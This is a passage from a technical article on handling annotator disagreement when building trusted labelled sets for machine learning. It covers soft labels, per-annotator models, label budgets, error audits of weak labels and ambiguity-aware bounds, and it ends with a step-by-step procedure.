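| Original single label | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Soft label for the whole category | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Vote shares for each image | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Single labels sampled from each image's votes | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Sampled labels did as well as soft labels, as the calculation for 60/40 items predicts. Soft labels for a whole category did worse, so the networks learned something from how people disagreed about particular images, not only from the general similarity between cats and dogs.

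These are old networks, and the dataset is a weak test for contested items. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) points out that most CIFAR-10H images clearly belong to one category. The accuracy comparison also mixes two changes, because the votes can both correct a wrong original label and show how people disagree.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of correcting labels from the effect of using soft labels by training models on the original labels, the majority of new votes and the full vote shares. On a set of deliberately ambiguous images, moving from the new majority to vote shares raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points. The gain was much smaller on MNIST, a standard collection of mostly clear handwritten digits. Soft labels therefore seem most useful on the items hardest to label, and correcting the majority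 label doesn't account for all of their benefit.

Accuracy here means agreement with the most popular new label, so the gain doesn't come just from spreading out the probabilities. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* illustrates the other expected effect with one example from each of three datasets. On items where people disagree, the soft-label model spreads its probability roughly in line with their answers, while the model trained on single labels puts nearly all of it on one answer.

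### Ten labels for a thousand items

In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) tested soft labels for NLI without increasing the total number of labels. They replaced 10,000 single-label training items with 1,000 ChaosNLI items that had ten labels each. They trained RoBERTa and tested it on 500 other ChaosNLI items from each dataset.

They also tried temperature scaling, a correction that takes little computation. It multiplies all the model's scores by one number, chosen so that the model's predictions have the same average entropy as people's votes. In the table, accuracy is how often the model agrees with the majority of 100 annotators, and a lower KL divergence means a closer match to their votes.

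| Version | KL, SNLI | KL, MNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 0.548 | 0.799 | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| The same model with temperature scaling | 0.281 | 0.324 | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| With 1,000 items labelled ten times | 0.203 | 0.179 | 74.0% | 69.0% |

Temperature scaling can't change which label ranks first, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Label smoothing produced some unlikely combinations of labels. People rarely split between "entailment" and "contradiction", and the less popular of those two labels had an average share of only 0.03. Smoothing raised the model's figure from 0.02 to 0.06, while training on the extra votes raised it to 0.04.

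Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from a change of annotators. The added items came from ChaosNLI, whose annotators also supplied the test labels. On MNLI, agreement with the original labels fell from 67.0 to 64.6 per cent, while agreement with the new labels rose. The model may have learned how the new annotators use "entailment" as well as how much they disagree. Separating these two effects would require a version of the experiment with 10,000 single labels from the new annotators.

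The swap also has a drawback when there is little data overall. With a budget of 15,000 labels, accuracy against SNLI's original labels fell from 66.8 to 62.4 per cent, although accuracy against the new majority rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model saw too few different examples. They found no difference between five, ten and twenty labels per item when the total number of labels stayed the same.

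### Predicting each annotator

Soft labels don't record which annotator chose which label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by training models to predict each annotator's label. One of their datasets contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post.

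Majority labels on contested examples can be inconsistent. If one post goes to three annotators who mostly find a phrase hateful, and a similar post goes to three who mostly don't, the two posts get opposite labels. For a model trained on majority labels, the difference is noise, although each annotator may have been entirely consistent.

The researchers compared an ordinary model trained on majority labels with three other designs: a separate model for each annotator, a shared model with one output per annotator, and a shared model with a small extra layer for each annotator. Each of these three designs took a majority vote of its 18 predictions. The table shows how well they predicted the original majority label.

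| Design | F1 | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared model, one output each | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Shared model, one layer each | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The shared model with separate layers did best and needed little more compute to train than the ordinary one. The variance of its 18 predictions matched human disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. The separate models did badly, presumably because each learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled.

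The results on emotions in Reddit comments were less clear. With all 82 annotators, the best design beat the ordinary model on two of six emotions. Twenty-nine of them had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present. After the researchers removed the annotators with few labels, the design beat the ordinary model on four of the six, though the scores still overlapped. These experiments used BERT, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

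*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and predicts one answer per group, to avoid the shortage of labels. It reports better results than both majority labels and models of individual annotators, with less computation.

Neither approach is well suited to training on a small trusted set. If 500 items need five labels each and 25 people split the work evenly, each person labels only 100 items, far fewer than the number at which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had problems. Annotator identifiers are still useful for checking whether one person or group accounts for most of the disagreement.

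### More items or more labels per item?

A share p estimated from m independent votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For an evenly divided item, this is 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100. Five votes are too few to distinguish an even split from an 80–20 split with any confidence.

For estimating an average over the whole dataset, however, labelling new items helps more than relabelling the same ones. Suppose the true share of "yes" labels averages 50 per cent across items, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the budget covers 5,000 labels. With n items and m labels each, the squared standard error of the average is 0.09/n + 0.16/(nm). Since nm is fixed at 5,000, the second term is constant and the error depends only on the number of items.

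| Design | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error for one evenly divided item |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 items, 1 label each | 0.7 points | 50 points |
| 1,000 items, 5 labels each | 1.1 points | 22 points |
| 250 items, 20 labels each | 2.0 points | 11 points |
| 50 items, 100 labels each | 4.3 points | 5 points |

A trusted set should represent the whole dataset and show which of its items people dispute. Collecting labels in two rounds is a reasonable compromise. If researchers collect five labels for each of 500 items, then 20 more for each of the 150 items whose labelers disagreed, they need 5,500 labels, compared with 12,500 if every item got 25.

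The first round will miss some disputes. All five annotators will agree by chance on 6 per cent of items that divide people evenly and on 33 per cent of items that divide people 80 to 20. A random sample of the unanimous items should therefore get extra labels too. For items chosen because an annotator dissented, the new labels alone give a fairer estimate of how people divide, because the first five labels helped determine which items were chosen.

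A soft label doesn't record how many votes support it. Three "yes" votes out of five and 60 out of 100 both become 0.6. Gruber and colleagues discuss a format in which the label is a distribution over the possible shares of "yes" votes. If every share is assumed equally likely beforehand, three votes out of five give a distribution with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and 60 out of 100 give one of about 5. A training method could then give more weight to the second label, though Gruber and colleagues observe that people don't naturally give answers in this form.

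Gruber and colleagues mainly study active learning, in which a model helps choose the items that people label next. Most methods assume that each item has one correct label, that annotators supply it without error and that every item costs the same to label. A common rule is to pick the items with the highest predicted entropy. Like the search for hard items that Li and Michael analysed, this rule favours evenly split items even when the model has little left to learn from them.

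They describe an alternative from Baumler and colleagues that first trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree. It then picks the items where that prediction differs most from the main model's entropy.

| Main model | Predicted votes | Highest entropy picks it? | Largest difference picks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | Yes | No |
| 50–50 | Unanimous | Yes | Yes |
| Certain | 50–50 | No | Yes |

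The method in the last row is the most useful for contested items because it catches overconfidence, but it depends on predicting disagreement, which current models do only roughly. Gruber and colleagues' paper is a conceptual review without experiments, so it doesn't show how much such a rule would reduce labelling. Items a model selects this way can improve training, but because they aren't a random sample, they can't by themselves give an error rate for the whole dataset.

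### An audit of 500 items

Suppose a trusted set of 500 randomly sampled items contains 400 on which nearly all annotators agree and 100 that they dispute. Researchers compare a weak model's labels with the gold labels.

| Items | Number | Departures from gold | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 25 | 6.25% |
| Disputed | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 500 | 75 | 15% |

The raw error rate is 15 per cent, which is also the real error rate if none of the 50 departures on disputed items is defensible. If all 50 are defensible, only the 25 departures on clear items are real errors, and the real rate is 5 per cent. The real rate is therefore between 5 and 15 per cent, assuming that the gold labels on clear items are right and those on disputed items are at least defensible.

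Reviewers can narrow the range by checking the 50 disputed departures against an accepted set. If they judge 40 defensible and the other 10 wrong, the weak model made 35 real errors in total, or 7 per cent. They should also check some answers that matched the gold label, without being told which ones matched, since a match can be a shared mistake.

If the researchers use the 15 per cent figure to correct 10,000 new weak labels with the same mixture of items, they will expect 1,200 departures among the 8,000 clear items and 300 among the 2,000 disputed ones. The actual numbers are about 500 and 1,000. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the correction turns every weak "yes" into an 85 per cent "yes". The right figure is about 94 per cent for clear items and 50 per cent for disputed ones.

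The correction method by Hendrycks and colleagues estimates separate rates for each true label, but it doesn't separate clear items from disputed ones either. A single rate also becomes inaccurate when the share of disputed items changes. If 40 per cent of the new items are disputed instead of 20, the weak labels will differ from the gold labels 23.75 per cent of the time, even though the weak model behaves as before on each kind of item.

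It is better to keep the two rates separate, although they are only estimates. The 95 per cent interval for the error rate is about 4 to 9 per cent with 400 clear items, and the interval for departures is about 40 to 60 per cent with 100 disputed items. To use the separate rates on new data, researchers also need a way to tell which new items are disputed, and any mistakes in that step will again obscure the difference between the rates.

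### Ambiguity-aware bounds

Sometimes researchers want only an overall figure, such as the share of speeches that use emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds for this case that don't require a single label for every text. Let Ŷᵢ be 1 if text i has the label "yes" and 0 if it has "no". Let Aᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The average θ over N texts then satisfies

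(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ ≤ θ ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ]

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper bound counts every one as "yes", so they differ by the share of ambiguous texts.

Nobody can review every text in a large corpus, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models, which was higher on texts that divided people, as a first guess. Let Âᵢ be 1 if the models' disagreement flags the text. People then review a random subset, in which each text had a known probability π of inclusion. With Sᵢ equal to 1 for a reviewed text and 0 for any other, the adjusted value is

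Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ/π)(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)

This value replaces Aᵢ in the bounds. An unreviewed text keeps its flag as its value. If people review one text in 20 and find an ambiguous text that the models missed, its value becomes 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20, because it stands for about 20 such texts in the corpus. A clear text that the models wrongly flagged as ambiguous gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. These values make no sense for a single text, but on average they give the right bounds.

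Suppose a corpus has 10,000 texts and people review 500 of them at random.

| | Flagged by models | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the corpus | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Texts labelled "yes" | 500 | 3,000 |
| Texts reviewed | 50 | 450 |
| Reviewed texts that people find ambiguous | 40 | 45 |
| Texts with a wrong flag | 10 clear, 5 of them labelled "yes" | 45 ambiguous, 25 of them labelled "yes" |

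The flags alone give a lower bound of 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30 per cent. Adding the 1,000 flagged texts gives an upper bound of 40 per cent.

After the review, the estimated number of ambiguous texts is 1,000 + 20 × (45 − 10) = 1,700, and the estimated number of clear "yes" texts is 3,000 − 20 × (25 − 5) = 2,600. The adjusted bounds are therefore 26 and 43 per cent. The original range was too narrow because the models had missed many ambiguous texts. Because only 500 texts were available for review, each adjusted bound has a standard error of about one percentage point.

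This version assumes that all the labels on clear texts are correct, which isn't safe for weak labels. An extended version lets reviewers correct those labels as well. If they find nine clear, unflagged texts wrongly labelled "yes" and three wrongly labelled "no", the surplus of six "yes" labels represents 120 texts, so both bounds fall by 1.2 points, to 24.8 and 41.8 per cent.

The bounds make sense when several answers are defensible under a rule and the rule favours none of them. Nakamura and colleagues contrast the bounds with a method that repeatedly draws one human label per text and averages the results. That average depends on how many annotators happened to favour each reading. But if the goal is to measure what share of people find a comment toxic, an ordinary average of the votes with a standard error is enough.

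### When the bounds are too wide

The bounds are useful only if they settle whether the error rate is low enough for the intended use. In the audit of 500 items, a range of 5 to 15 per cent shows that the weak model's error rate is below 20 per cent, but not whether it is below 10. Treating all 100 disputed items as unresolved would raise the upper bound to 25 per cent, because even an answer that matched the gold label might then be wrong.

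Comparisons between groups become inconclusive sooner. Suppose 40 per cent of one party's speeches and 30 per cent of another's are clearly emotive, and 12 per cent of each party's speeches are ambiguous. The first party's share lies between 40 and 52 per cent, and the second's between 30 and 42. The difference could be from −2 to 22 points, so the data don't show which party is more emotive. In general, the order is certain only if the gap between the clear shares is larger than the share of ambiguous texts in the lower group.

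Nakamura and colleagues encountered this problem in a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 randomly chosen passages and judged 24 of them ambiguous. One described climate change as a grave threat to human survival but didn't mention security or the Security Council. They then used seven models to label all 4,525 passages and estimated a regression relating the labels to features of each country.

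A regression coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels, Σ wᵢYᵢ, with some positive and some negative weights. For the lower bound, each ambiguous passage gets the label 1 if its weight is negative and 0 if it is positive. For the upper bound, these labels are swapped. Only about 12 per cent of the reviewed passages were ambiguous, but choosing different defensible labels for them could change the sign of a coefficient. Other methods gave much more precise estimates because they assumed that each passage had one correct label.

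These bounds describe the worst cases, in which every ambiguous text falls on the side that moves the result most. Bounds that are too wide are still a reason to return to the coding rules. Nakamura and colleagues intend the bounds for ambiguity that remains after researchers have clarified those rules.

### A procedure for building the set

1. Decide whether the labels should apply a rule or record people's opinions, and choose annotators to match. This determines whether a minority label can be an error, which is the main point in dispute between those who would resolve disagreement and those who would keep it.

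2. Write the instructions and have several people apply them independently to a small random sample. Discuss the disagreements, revise the instructions and repeat with new items until clearer wording no longer helps. Several models can help find further borderline cases, but leave out any model that agrees with people much less than they agree with one another.

3. Draw the trusted set at random from the items that the weak model will label. If disputed items are rare, draw extra ones from those that models flag, and record every item's chance of selection so that the final averages can correct for it.

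4. Collect about five independent labels per item without showing annotators the weak model's answer. Store each vote with an annotator identifier, and ask which other labels the person would accept.

5. Collect at least 20 more labels for items with any dissent and for a random sample of the unanimous ones. If the budget is too small, use fewer labels per item before reducing the variety of items.

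6. Have trained reviewers read the reasons for the competing labels. They should remove slips, correct the gold label where most people made the same mistake, and record every defensible label where there is more than one. An item that they can't resolve should stay marked as unresolved.

7. Divide the items at random into one part for training or correcting the weak labels and another for testing. Use single labels for the clear training items. For disputed ones, use vote shares if the aim is to predict opinion, or an accepted set if the aim is to avoid indefensible answers.

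8. Report results for clear and disputed items separately, with the number of items in each group. Give bounds for any overall figure that depends on unresolved labels.

9. Draw a new random sample whenever the weak model, the instructions or the source of the items changes, because the old error rates may no longer apply.
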